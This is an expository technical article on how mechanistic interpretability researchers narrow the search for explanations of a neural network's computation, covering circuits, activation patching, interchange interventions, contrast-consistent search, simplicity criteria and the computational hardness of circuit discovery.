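# Narrowing the search for explanations of a neural network's internal computation: abstract criteria and automated interpretability agents

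## What a hypothesis about a network's internals is, and how many there are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that works out which algorithm a trained neural network runs and describes it in terms a person can follow. Researchers can read and change every number in the network, whereas neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) remarks that, in one sense, these researchers already know all the low-level causal facts. But those facts form an enormous list of multiplications and additions, and reading it doesn't explain why a language model produced one word rather than another. Researchers want a much shorter account that still holds for the actual numbers.

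Short explanations of a network's internal computation are easy to invent, and there are far too many to test one by one. Researchers narrow the search with abstract criteria that any acceptable explanation must meet. More recently, they have also used language-model agents that propose explanations of another network and run experiments on it. How much the search needs to be narrowed depends on what counts as a candidate explanation.

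### Components and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can study or alter separately. The smallest is a neuron, which holds a single activation. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also have attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position on its own.

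A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims produces a particular behaviour. This assumes that a small part of the network produces most of that behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count this among the field's key assumptions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. It has some support from pruning studies, which suggest that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections is critical to its performance.

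*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. When they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its usual margin between the right name and the wrong one.

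### What runs, and where

A list of 26 attention heads locates a computation in GPT-2 Small but doesn't describe it. Wang and colleagues paired the list with an algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The algorithm alone would explain just as little about GPT-2 Small, because the model might solve the task another way. An explanation needs both the algorithm and its location, which Méloux and colleagues call the "what" and the "where".

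Researchers usually write the "what" as a *high-level causal model*, a small algorithm made of variables and the functions that link them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) divides the variables into inputs, outputs and inner variables. The inner variables distinguish one hypothesis from another, since every algorithm that solves the task has the same inputs and outputs. The "where" is an *alignment map*, which specifies which activations stand for which variable. In the simplest case, a neuron's activation stands for "true" above some threshold and "false" below it. The definition in Méloux and colleagues also allows the joint activations of two neurons to represent a variable with three values, and allows a map to leave some activations without meaning.

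A *hypothesis* about a network's internals is a claim that specific components carry out a specific algorithm. Changing either the algorithm or the components gives a different hypothesis.

### Testing by swapping activations

Researchers test such claims by changing an activation while the network runs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example. A tiny network receives the input (0, 1), computes the activations −0.34 and 0.94, and outputs −1.2, which stands for "false" because it is not above zero. If the experimenter replaces −0.34 with 1.34 and the network finishes its computation, the output becomes 0.48, or "true". Setting the corresponding inner variable of the matching logical formula to "true" also changes the formula's output to "true".

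In *activation patching*, the replacement value comes from another run of the same network. A researcher runs GPT-2 Small on the sentence about Mary and John, but replaces one head's activation with the one it produced for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, the head was carrying information the task needs. Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant, path patching, which passes the replacement only along chosen routes. On the direct route to the output, only a few heads had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply reduced the preference for the right name, while patching two others increased it, which showed that those two had been lowering that preference.

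Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter makes the same swap in the network and in the high-level causal model, then checks whether the network's output matches the one the model predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6). With the same swap, the algorithm computes (4 + 5) + 3, so the network should output 12 if the hypothesis is right. If it outputs 9 or 15, the hypothesis is wrong.

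An answer of 12 is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, however, because the swap would also give 12 if the location carried y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z. If the second input is (4, 5, 9) instead, the x + y hypothesis still predicts 12, but the other two predict 15. Experimenters therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs for testing a single hypothesis about a single location.

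Usage of the terms "patching" and "interchange intervention" varies, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats them as two names for one method. The difference that matters for narrowing the search is whether an explicit algorithm had to predict the result.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Nobody can try every algorithm in every part of a network, so researchers settle on either the part or the algorithm first. Méloux and colleagues call these two orders "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

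Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit first. They began at the output and worked backwards, finding the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. At each step they studied what the newly found heads attend to and copy. There are too many possible circuits to enumerate, so researchers usually restrict the search by scoring components one at a time. For heads, this takes 144 tests instead of one for every combination, but the results can mislead. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been nearly inactive took over the job. Interpreting a circuit after it has been found requires a separate search. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives this task to an AI agent, which receives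 a circuit that others have already located and has to explain its parts.

Algorithm-first work, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls top-down, begins with a list of algorithms the network might be running. Geiger and colleagues (2021) took their algorithm from logic. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the algorithm compared matching phrases in the two sentences and combined the results. They then looked for each of the algorithm's inner variables in BERT, a language model they had trained further on the task. Any location could in principle have been the right one, but they called testing all of them intractable, so they looked for the variable about a given phrase mainly at the positions of that phrase's words, plus two special marker positions. Testing each combination of variable and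 location still took a million swaps, because they paired 1,000 sampled examples with one another.

Later work has made the search for locations much more efficient. *Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a variable in directions that run across many neurons and adjusts those directions by gradient descent, the same step-by-step optimisation that trains networks. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), the network and the high-level causal model stay fixed during this procedure and only the alignment changes, so the method automates the search for where a network implements an algorithm, but somebody must choose the algorithm first.

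### How many hypotheses there are

GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the name task is among the simplest natural-language tasks. The table counts hypotheses at the coarse level of whole attention heads.

| Candidates | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets of the 144 heads | 2¹⁴⁴ | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Subsets, with one of six roles for each head included | 7¹⁴⁴ | about 5 × 10¹²¹ |
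| Role assignments once 18 heads remain | 6¹⁸ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Placements of three variables, one head each | 144 × 143 × 142 | about 2.9 million |
| Placements of three variables, any group of heads each | 4¹⁴⁴ | about 5 × 10⁸⁶ |

The figures of 18 heads and six roles come from the circuit of Wang and colleagues, who sorted 26 heads into seven classes. Excluding the class of eight backup heads, which contribute only when others fail, leaves 18 heads in six classes. Suppose causal tests have already identified these 18 heads, and each could have any of the six roles. This reduces the number of candidates from about 5 × 10¹²¹ to about 10¹⁴, but testing the remainder at a thousand per second would still take some 3,200 years.

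Even 10¹⁴ is an underestimate, because it assumes that the researcher already knows the six roles, which Wang and colleagues had to discover as they went. It also assumes that a head does one thing throughout the sentence. Wang and colleagues instead counted pairs of a head and a word position, and their circuit makes up 1.1% of these pairs. That implies roughly 2,400 pairs, and the number of subsets of 2,400 things has about 700 digits. But many of the 10¹⁴ assignments make no sense as algorithms. For example, a head that removes the repeated name has to act before the head that outputs the remaining one. Such conditions can rule out a great many assignments without a separate experiment for each.

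### What a restriction can act on

A researcher can shrink these numbers by limiting the components, the algorithms or the alignment maps, but each limit may exclude the true explanation. Wang and colleagues limited the components by studying only attention heads and leaving the MLP layers alone. But the model could no longer do the task when they disabled every MLP layer after the first, so their circuit omits something essential.

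Limits on alignment maps carry the same risk. If every variable must map to its own set of neurons, the number of possible maps is finite. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that researchers typically consider this assumption too strong for deep networks. If variables can lie along any direction in activation space, there are uncountably many possible maps.

The number of possible algorithms also grows quickly. For a GPT-2 Small model trained to add three numbers, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes five states that a layer might be in: nothing summed yet, any one of three pairs summed, or everything summed. The researchers wrote out each state by hand as one or more high-level causal models. This is feasible for a sum of three numbers, but there is no obvious list to write for tasks that people don't know how to solve themselves,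 such as predicting how a protein folds.

Méloux and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and that earlier work had proposed a few by hand. This still appears to be true for language models. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) says that the researcher supplies the high-level causal model or the alignment. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar say the same of most current applications, but also present a way to learn the high-level causal model from the activations.

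The method of Saulus and colleagues assumes that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. Neuron A affects neuron B only if some factor takes input from A and passes output to B. An optimiser fits these connections and their associated functions to recorded activations, and the factors become the variables of the algorithm. The researchers prove that the pattern of connections to the factors is unique, apart from the order of the factors, if each factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one neuron driven only by that factor.

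Saulus and colleagues tried the method on five networks of 96 neurons each, trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The expected intermediate steps are divisibility by 2 and by 3. On a scale where 1 is perfect dependence, the learned factors scored 0.72 on average against the expected concepts and 0.07 against irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. The factors clearly matched divisibility by 2 but only weakly matched divisibility by 3, at 0.32. They cannot tell whether the method missed that step or the networks never perform it. The comparison is also correlational, and they leave it to future work to intervene on the learned factors and steer a network's output. The user must choose the number of factors in advance, and nobody has yet shown that the method scales to a language model.

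AI agents can also propose candidate hypotheses. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one that designs experiments on a model's components and revises its hypotheses about their roles as results come in (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). No expert has to list the hypotheses, but Haklay and colleagues warn that a language model may simply recall explanations that researchers have already published.

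## The criteria, and what each one rules out

About 10¹⁴ role assignments remain for just 18 heads of GPT-2 Small, so a useful criterion has to remove many hypotheses at once. *Causal relevance* removes hypotheses that give a role to a component that doesn't affect the behaviour. *Required relations* are conditions that a hypothesis's variables must meet together, such as what each one depends on and which comes first. Researchers also limit the alignment map and prefer simpler algorithms.

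### Causal relevance

Geiger and colleagues define direct causation between variables by saying that Y directly affects X if changing Y alone changes X under at least one setting of all the other variables. Similarly, a component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing it changes the output in at least one state of the rest of the network. A single experiment can show that a component is relevant, but showing that it is irrelevant would take an experiment for every state of the rest of the network, so claims of irrelevance stay provisional.

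In practice, experimenters test two narrower properties. A component is *necessary* if removing it breaks the behaviour. A group of components is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when the experimenter removes everything else. Removing a component means replacing its activation with an average or a value from another run, so the result depends partly on the choice of replacement. The 26 heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues are largely sufficient for the name task, but that doesn't show that each one is necessary.

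Tests of single components go wrong when components work together:

| How two components combine | Remove one | Remove both |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | No change | Behaviour breaks |
| Both are needed | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour breaks |
| Their effects cancel | Behaviour changes | No change |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, an experimenter who removes one at a time will wrongly discard both, as can happen with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Testing whether each component is sufficient alone wrongly discards pairs in which both are needed. Removing components in groups catches both arrangements but can miss a pair whose effects cancel. Larger groups also require many more tests, since GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

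Wang and colleagues therefore judged their circuit by three conditions, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss as general criteria for circuits. Write F for a score of how well the behaviour works, M for the whole model and C for the circuit. *Faithfulness* is sufficiency: F(C) should be close to F(M). *Completeness* applies the same comparison after further damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

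|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

Suppose a circuit includes a main head but leaves out its backup. The circuit passes the faithfulness test because the main head is enough. If the experimenter then removes the main head from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model still works, because it has the backup. This difference shows that the circuit is missing a part.

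*Minimality* works against padding. For every component v in the circuit there must be some subset K of the other components such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

A backup head can pass this test even though removing it alone changes nothing, because K may contain the main head. These definitions account for joint effects, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and researchers can check only some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that a circuit can't always satisfy all three conditions at once.

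Causal relevance limits where an algorithm can run, but it hardly narrows down which algorithm it is.

### Dependence, invariance and order

Conditions on the variables are better at distinguishing algorithms. In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, A, B and C, a hypothesis that places the partial sum A+B at some location must meet two conditions. *Dependence* requires that replacing the activation at that location with one from an input with a different A+B changes the output by exactly the difference between the two sums. *Invariance* requires that the output stay the same when the replacement comes from an input with the same A+B, even if the inputs differ in other ways.

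Invariance is easy to overlook, but it rules out many candidates. If a location carries A+B, running the network on (1, 2, 3) with that location's activation taken from (2, 1, 9) should leave the output at 6, because A+B = 3 for both inputs. The output would rise to 11 if the location carried B+C, to 13 if it carried A+C, and to 12 if it carried the complete sum. A test that checks only whether the output changes when A+B changes would accept a location holding the complete sum, because the complete sum responds to every change in A+B.

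Geiger and colleagues also give a condition that experimenters can check without any swap. If two inputs produce the same activation at a location but require different values of the variable, the location cannot carry that variable. One value of the variable may, however, correspond to many activations. They borrow an example from the philosophy of causation, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Crimson makes it peck, but scarlet would too, so "red" is a better variable than "crimson" for explaining why it pecks.

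The *order of computation* rules out some hypotheses before any experiment is run. Heads in the same layer of a transformer run in parallel, so a head can use results only from earlier layers. Suppose three variables depend on one another in sequence, and each sits in a different one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. There are about 2.9 million ways to place them, but only 380,160 (13%) put each variable in a later layer than the one before it.

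In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used order and invariance together on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They gave it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months in a circle, so it might find the answer by moving round the circle, which adds and wraps at 12 in a single operation. Or it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then convert 14 into February.

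To establish the order, Feucht and colleagues searched each layer for directions carrying the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted output almost every time. Just after the MLP, the success rate of that swap fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost perfectly. The MLP in layer 18 therefore appears to combine the two inputs, which rules out any hypothesis that places this step much earlier or later.

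The two algorithms differ in what information the result must discard. Wrapping at 12 gives March for sums of both 3 and 15, while ordinary addition keeps them distinct. Feucht and colleagues moved activations from month questions into plain addition prompts, and activations from "six months after August" made the model output 14. The swap produced the ordinary sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. For month questions the model had answered incorrectly, the swap still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with direct wrapping, but they leave a substantial share of cases unexplained.

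### Writing the conditions before the mechanism is known

Researchers can state conditions like these without knowing how the network does the task. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) call them desiderata. Each desideratum is a set of triples, and each triple contains an original input, an alternate input and a target output. The target is what the network should output on the original input after the activations of the components in question are replaced with their activations on the alternate input.

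They looked for the components that fetch the value of x when a language model completes a simple expression containing x and y. One set of triples expresses *value dependence*. For example, the original input assigns 20 to x and 31 to y and asks for x + y, and the alternate assigns 60 to x instead. After the swap, the answer should be 91, as it is for the alternate. The other set expresses *operation invariance*. Here the alternate keeps the original values but asks for x − y. A component that only fetches x does the same job in both expressions, so the answer should stay at 51 after the swap.

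Neither condition names a component or describes how the fetching works. For each condition d, Davies and colleagues average the error over its n triples,

L(d) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(output after the swap, target),

and add the averages for all the conditions. An optimiser then looks for a small group of components that makes the total low. Value dependence alone would also admit components that carry the finished answer, because swapping the finished answer turns 51 into 91 as well. Operation invariance excludes them, since a finished answer taken from the subtraction would be −11. In their trial on the language model LLaMA-13B, adding the second condition did move the search from late MLP layers to attention heads in the middle of the network.

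The researcher still has to guess that a separate fetching step exists. If it doesn't, the search may return nothing or a poor compromise, and either result is hard to distinguish from a failure of the search itself. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) had this problem when it searched six language models for internal features that represent broken grammatical rules. Each feature had to meet three criteria at once. For instance, removing its activation had to affect ungrammatical sentences but not grammatical ones. Across thirteen grammatical phenomena, many cases met one of the criteria, but very few met all three. The models may have no such features, but the paper also allows that its score for picking candidates missed them, that the method for splitting activations into features merged them with others, or that they stretch across several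 layers.

### Logical consistency

A more ambitious idea is to find a variable from the logic it must obey, without labelled examples or swaps. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to know whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, even when the text it writes is false. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share.

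Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). The researchers record the model's activations for both, and subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from one group and the average of all the "No" texts from the other, so that the last word itself is less of a giveaway. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations, then gives each text a probability p of being true. In CCS it is a weighted sum of activations squashed to lie between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over the pairs,

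L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

In early tests across ten datasets and five models, CCS beat the models' own calibrated answers, with an average accuracy of 71.2% against 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

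Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) then proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. Let h be any rule that sorts questions into 0 and 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's averaged answer is h, and its total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, so a probe that tracks truth cannot achieve a lower loss than one that tracks whether the number of letters is even.

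The loss excludes none of the 2ⁿ ways to sort n questions into two groups. Burns and colleagues trained on up to 600 examples per dataset, and 600 examples can be sorted in about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ ways.

A second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with one minus their values on those questions leaves the first term unchanged. It also leaves the second term unchanged if that term is modified to treat probabilities near 1 like those near 0. (The original term rewards only values near 0, so a probe that must give the same output for every input has its lowest loss at 0.4.) With this modification, every probe, however imperfect, has a counterpart with the same loss for every way of sorting the questions into two groups.

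Farquhar and colleagues note that the counterpart probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe may be unable to express them and training may never find them. There may also be some other reason that training produces a probe that tracks truth in practice. These caveats are less reassuring when there are fewer texts than dimensions in the activations, because a linear probe can then usually fit almost any sorting of its training examples.

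They therefore tested what CCS learns. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to movie reviews and fed them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods had identified the sentiment of the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to chance once the words were added. Many CCS probes instead perfectly separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, and probes that differed only in their random starting weights gave different answers. In a more realistic version, each review came with a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the methods learned to predict her opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only after Alice had repeated her opinion several times.

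Even the description "Alice's opinion" goes beyond the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only be detecting whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match.

Burns suggested that the method could still work if researchers listed all the features that pass the test and then found the one that represents truth. He expected there to be few. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. They doubt that adding more consistency conditions will help much, because these beliefs are consistent too. Neither side has counted the features that pass, so it remains unclear how far the condition narrows the search.

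Later work has mostly explained the failure and changed where it occurs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that subtracting the group averages removes only the most prominent distraction, the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, and that the next most prominent feature may still not be knowledge. Its method groups similar activations first and normalises each group separately. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term of the loss at a time on five datasets where CCS worked well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term but fell to 60–70% without the confidence term, so the consistency requirement that gave the method its name contributed less to accuracy. The confidence term steers the probe towards the directions along which activations vary most, and in a dataset of contrasting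 pairs these often correspond to the feature of interest.

Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the overall variation in a direction, because a direction along which nothing varies is trivially consistent and should not count. This version has an exact solution, performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on random starting weights. Its output also shows when a dataset contains several contrasting features, so that the pairs fail to isolate one.

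Newer methods that ask a model for coherent answers also depend on prominence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a deliberately unfair task, in which the "better" of two poems is whichever mentions the sun. The paper's method did no better than guessing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of techniques in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, most of the techniques picked up political leaning instead. No technique they tried was reliable, and combining several helped only partly.

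A required relation narrows the search only if the rival hypotheses violate it. Every yes-no property is the opposite of its own negation, so this relation cannot be used to distinguish one such property from another. CCS also does not test causal relevance, because it reads activations without changing them. Adding such a test would probably eliminate the banana probe, since there is little reason for its direction to influence a judgement about a film, but it might not eliminate the probe for Alice's opinion, which could well affect what the model writes.

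### Scoring a complete hypothesis

Interchange interventions test relevance and relations together, because the high-level causal model predicts an output for every swap. For n pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)].

Here N(b, s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, H(b, s) is the high-level causal model's output after the corresponding swap, and 1[…] is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues take the average over a probability distribution of swaps, so the score depends on which swaps the experimenter chooses. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps do nothing. IIA then measures only whether the network and the causal model give the same answers, so every causal model that solves the task gets the same score.

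Hardly any hypothesis reaches 100%, so someone also has to choose a cut-off. A low cut-off keeps false hypotheses, while a high cut-off may discard a hypothesis that is true but slightly incomplete.

### Limits on the alignment map

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that unrestricted alignment maps can match almost any algorithm to a network, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has little value without limits on the map. Two limits are common.

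A *linear* map lets a variable occupy only a flat subspace of the activations. Feucht and colleagues implement a swap of this kind as

h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀),

where h₀ is the activation on the original input, h₁ the one from the other input, and R a table of k perpendicular directions. The product Rᵀh reads off where an activation lies along those directions. The formula replaces these k coordinates with the ones from the other input and leaves everything else in the activation as it was. The choice of k matters a good deal. If k equals the full size of the activation, the swap replaces everything. Feucht and colleagues tried values of k up to 8 or 16, depending on the task, and the largest usually scored best, so part of a high score can come from the extra freedom.

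Even if a variable must correspond to a linear direction, there is more than one sensible way to choose that direction. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates true from false statements from the direction in which an activation must move to change how the model treats a statement. The two are the same only when the feature is uncorrelated with the other features in the data. So the direction a probe uses to read a variable accurately may still be the wrong one for changing it.

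The other common limit is that maps be *disjoint*, so that no part of the network carries two variables. Geiger and colleagues build this into their basic definition by dividing the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the parts to ignore. Three variables can be spread over 144 heads in about 10¹³⁰ ways if they may share heads, and in about 5 × 10⁸⁶ ways if they may not, which is still far too many to search. Requiring disjoint maps may also rule out the true hypothesis, because networks often store several concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Geiger and colleagues extend their theory to such cases by first translating the activations into new coordinates and requiring the variables to be separate there.

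### Simplicity

Several hypotheses often survive all of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied how networks solve the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, both of which appeared valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest ranking the remaining hypotheses by the qualities philosophers of science look for in a theory, among the most important of which is simplicity.

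*Parsimony* counts the things an explanation assumes, *conciseness* is the length of its description in bits, and *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. These three measures may rank the same explanations differently. Parsimony, for example, counts a simple part and a very intricate one as one thing each.

Simplicity easily rules out a lookup table as an explanation of the adding network. A table with an entry for each of the 1,000 possible inputs would also give the right answers, but there are 28 possible sums, so each entry takes nearly 5 bits and the whole table about 4,800. An instruction to add A and B and then C takes a few dozen bits at most in any reasonable notation. Simplicity does not help decide whether the network adds A and B first or B and C first.

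Accuracy has to count as well as simplicity, because otherwise the best explanation would be an empty one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine accuracy and complexity in a score, log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves this score. When both terms are in bits, adding one bit to an explanation lowers the score unless it at least doubles the probability of the data. This discourages patching a failing hypothesis with exceptions.

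Preferring simpler explanations can still lead to the wrong mechanism, because training doesn't have to produce the shortest algorithm. For calculations with months, moving round a circle of twelve is arguably simpler than adding ordinary numbers and converting the result to a month, but Llama-3.1-8B seems to add and convert. Addition becomes the simpler explanation if one explanation has to cover months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, since Feucht and colleagues found the same addition step in all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field undervalues explanations that unify different cases in this way, and they consider how to define simplicity for neural networks an open question.

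### Choosing tests that separate the survivors

For hypotheses that make different predictions, the choice of inputs decides how much each experiment is worth. Take the adding network with base input (1, 2, 3), and suppose a location carries A+B, B+C or A+C. The source (4, 5, 6) is useless, since all three hypotheses predict 12, and (4, 5, 9) still leaves B+C and A+C tied at 15. The source (4, 6, 9) separates all three:

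| The location carries | Calculation after the swap | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| A+B | (4 + 6) + 3 | 13 |
| B+C | 1 + (6 + 9) | 16 |
| A+C | (4 + 9) + 2 | 15 |

One test is now enough to identify which two inputs the location carries. The swap raises the original total of 6 by the differences between source and base in those two inputs. From (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), each input rises by 3, so any two of them add 6. From (1, 2, 3) to (4, 6, 9), the inputs rise by 3, 4 and 6, and every subset of these numbers has a different sum. The same test therefore also shows whether the location carries a single input (giving a total of 9, 10 or 12), the complete sum (19) or nothing relevant (6).

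Random inputs would have worked fairly well here. With digits from 0 to 9, about 81% of random pairs separate all three hypotheses, and a wrong hypothesis matches the network's output on only 6.7% of pairs. Random inputs work less well for networks that output "true" or "false", because a wrong hypothesis can match about half the time by chance.

A general limit follows from counting. Suppose there are N hypotheses, each test has k possible outcomes, and each hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty. After t tests there are at most kᵗ different sequences of outcomes, even if the experimenter picks each test in the light of the earlier results. Two hypotheses that predict the same sequence remain tied, so singling out any one of the N requires kᵗ ≥ N. In the worst case the experimenter therefore needs at least

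t ≥ log N / log k

tests. Three hypotheses and 28 possible sums give a minimum of one test, which the source (4, 6, 9) achieves. With yes-no outcomes the minimum would be two.

Distinguishing among the 10¹⁴ role assignments in GPT-2 Small takes at least 47 yes-no tests, while checking one assignment at a time takes about 10¹⁴. If all 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary were possible outcomes, three tests could be enough. On the name task, however, the model nearly always chooses between two names, so k, the number of possible outcomes per test, is close to 2.

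No real search comes near this minimum. Each test would have to split the remaining hypotheses about evenly, and finding such a test would require working out what every hypothesis predicts. Even a correct algorithm matches the network imperfectly, so experimenters also repeat each comparison over many inputs. If variables may lie along any direction in activation space, N is infinite, and no finite number of tests with finitely many outcomes can single out one map. If two hypotheses predict the same result for every swap the experimenter can make, further tests can't distinguish them, and the experimenter can choose between them only by limiting the map or preferring simplicity.

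## What theory says restriction can and cannot achieve

Limiting the alignment map and preferring simpler explanations both have drawbacks. Limiting the map rules out some hypotheses by assumption, and the assumption may be wrong. Preferring simplicity usually means looking for the smallest circuit that works, and in general nobody can expect to find it quickly.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

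In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They considered multilayer perceptrons, treated single neurons as the components, and turned common questions about circuits into precise search problems. Most of these problems have a *local* version, about the network's output on given inputs, and a *global* version, about its output on every possible input.

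| Question | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
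| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not another? | Efficient | Open |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one known breaking point? | Efficient | Open |

An efficient method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most believe that none exists. *NP-complete* problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed answers are quick to check. For example, checking a proposed circuit on one input only requires running it and comparing its output with the network's. Checking the global version requires considering every input, which makes the problem harder still. An efficient method for any of the other hard classes in the table would also give one for every NP-complete problem.

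Even small circuits can be hard to find in a large network. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose five neurons from 1,000, and about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five from 10,000. Ideally, search time would rise only mildly with the size of the network, even if it rose steeply with the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture, no method for finding sufficient circuits achieves this. The result holds even if the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. Bounding both depth and width would help, but only because the network would then be small enough to try every subset of its neurons.

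No efficient method can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within a percentage as small as the researcher likes. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of method that may sometimes fail or run slowly.

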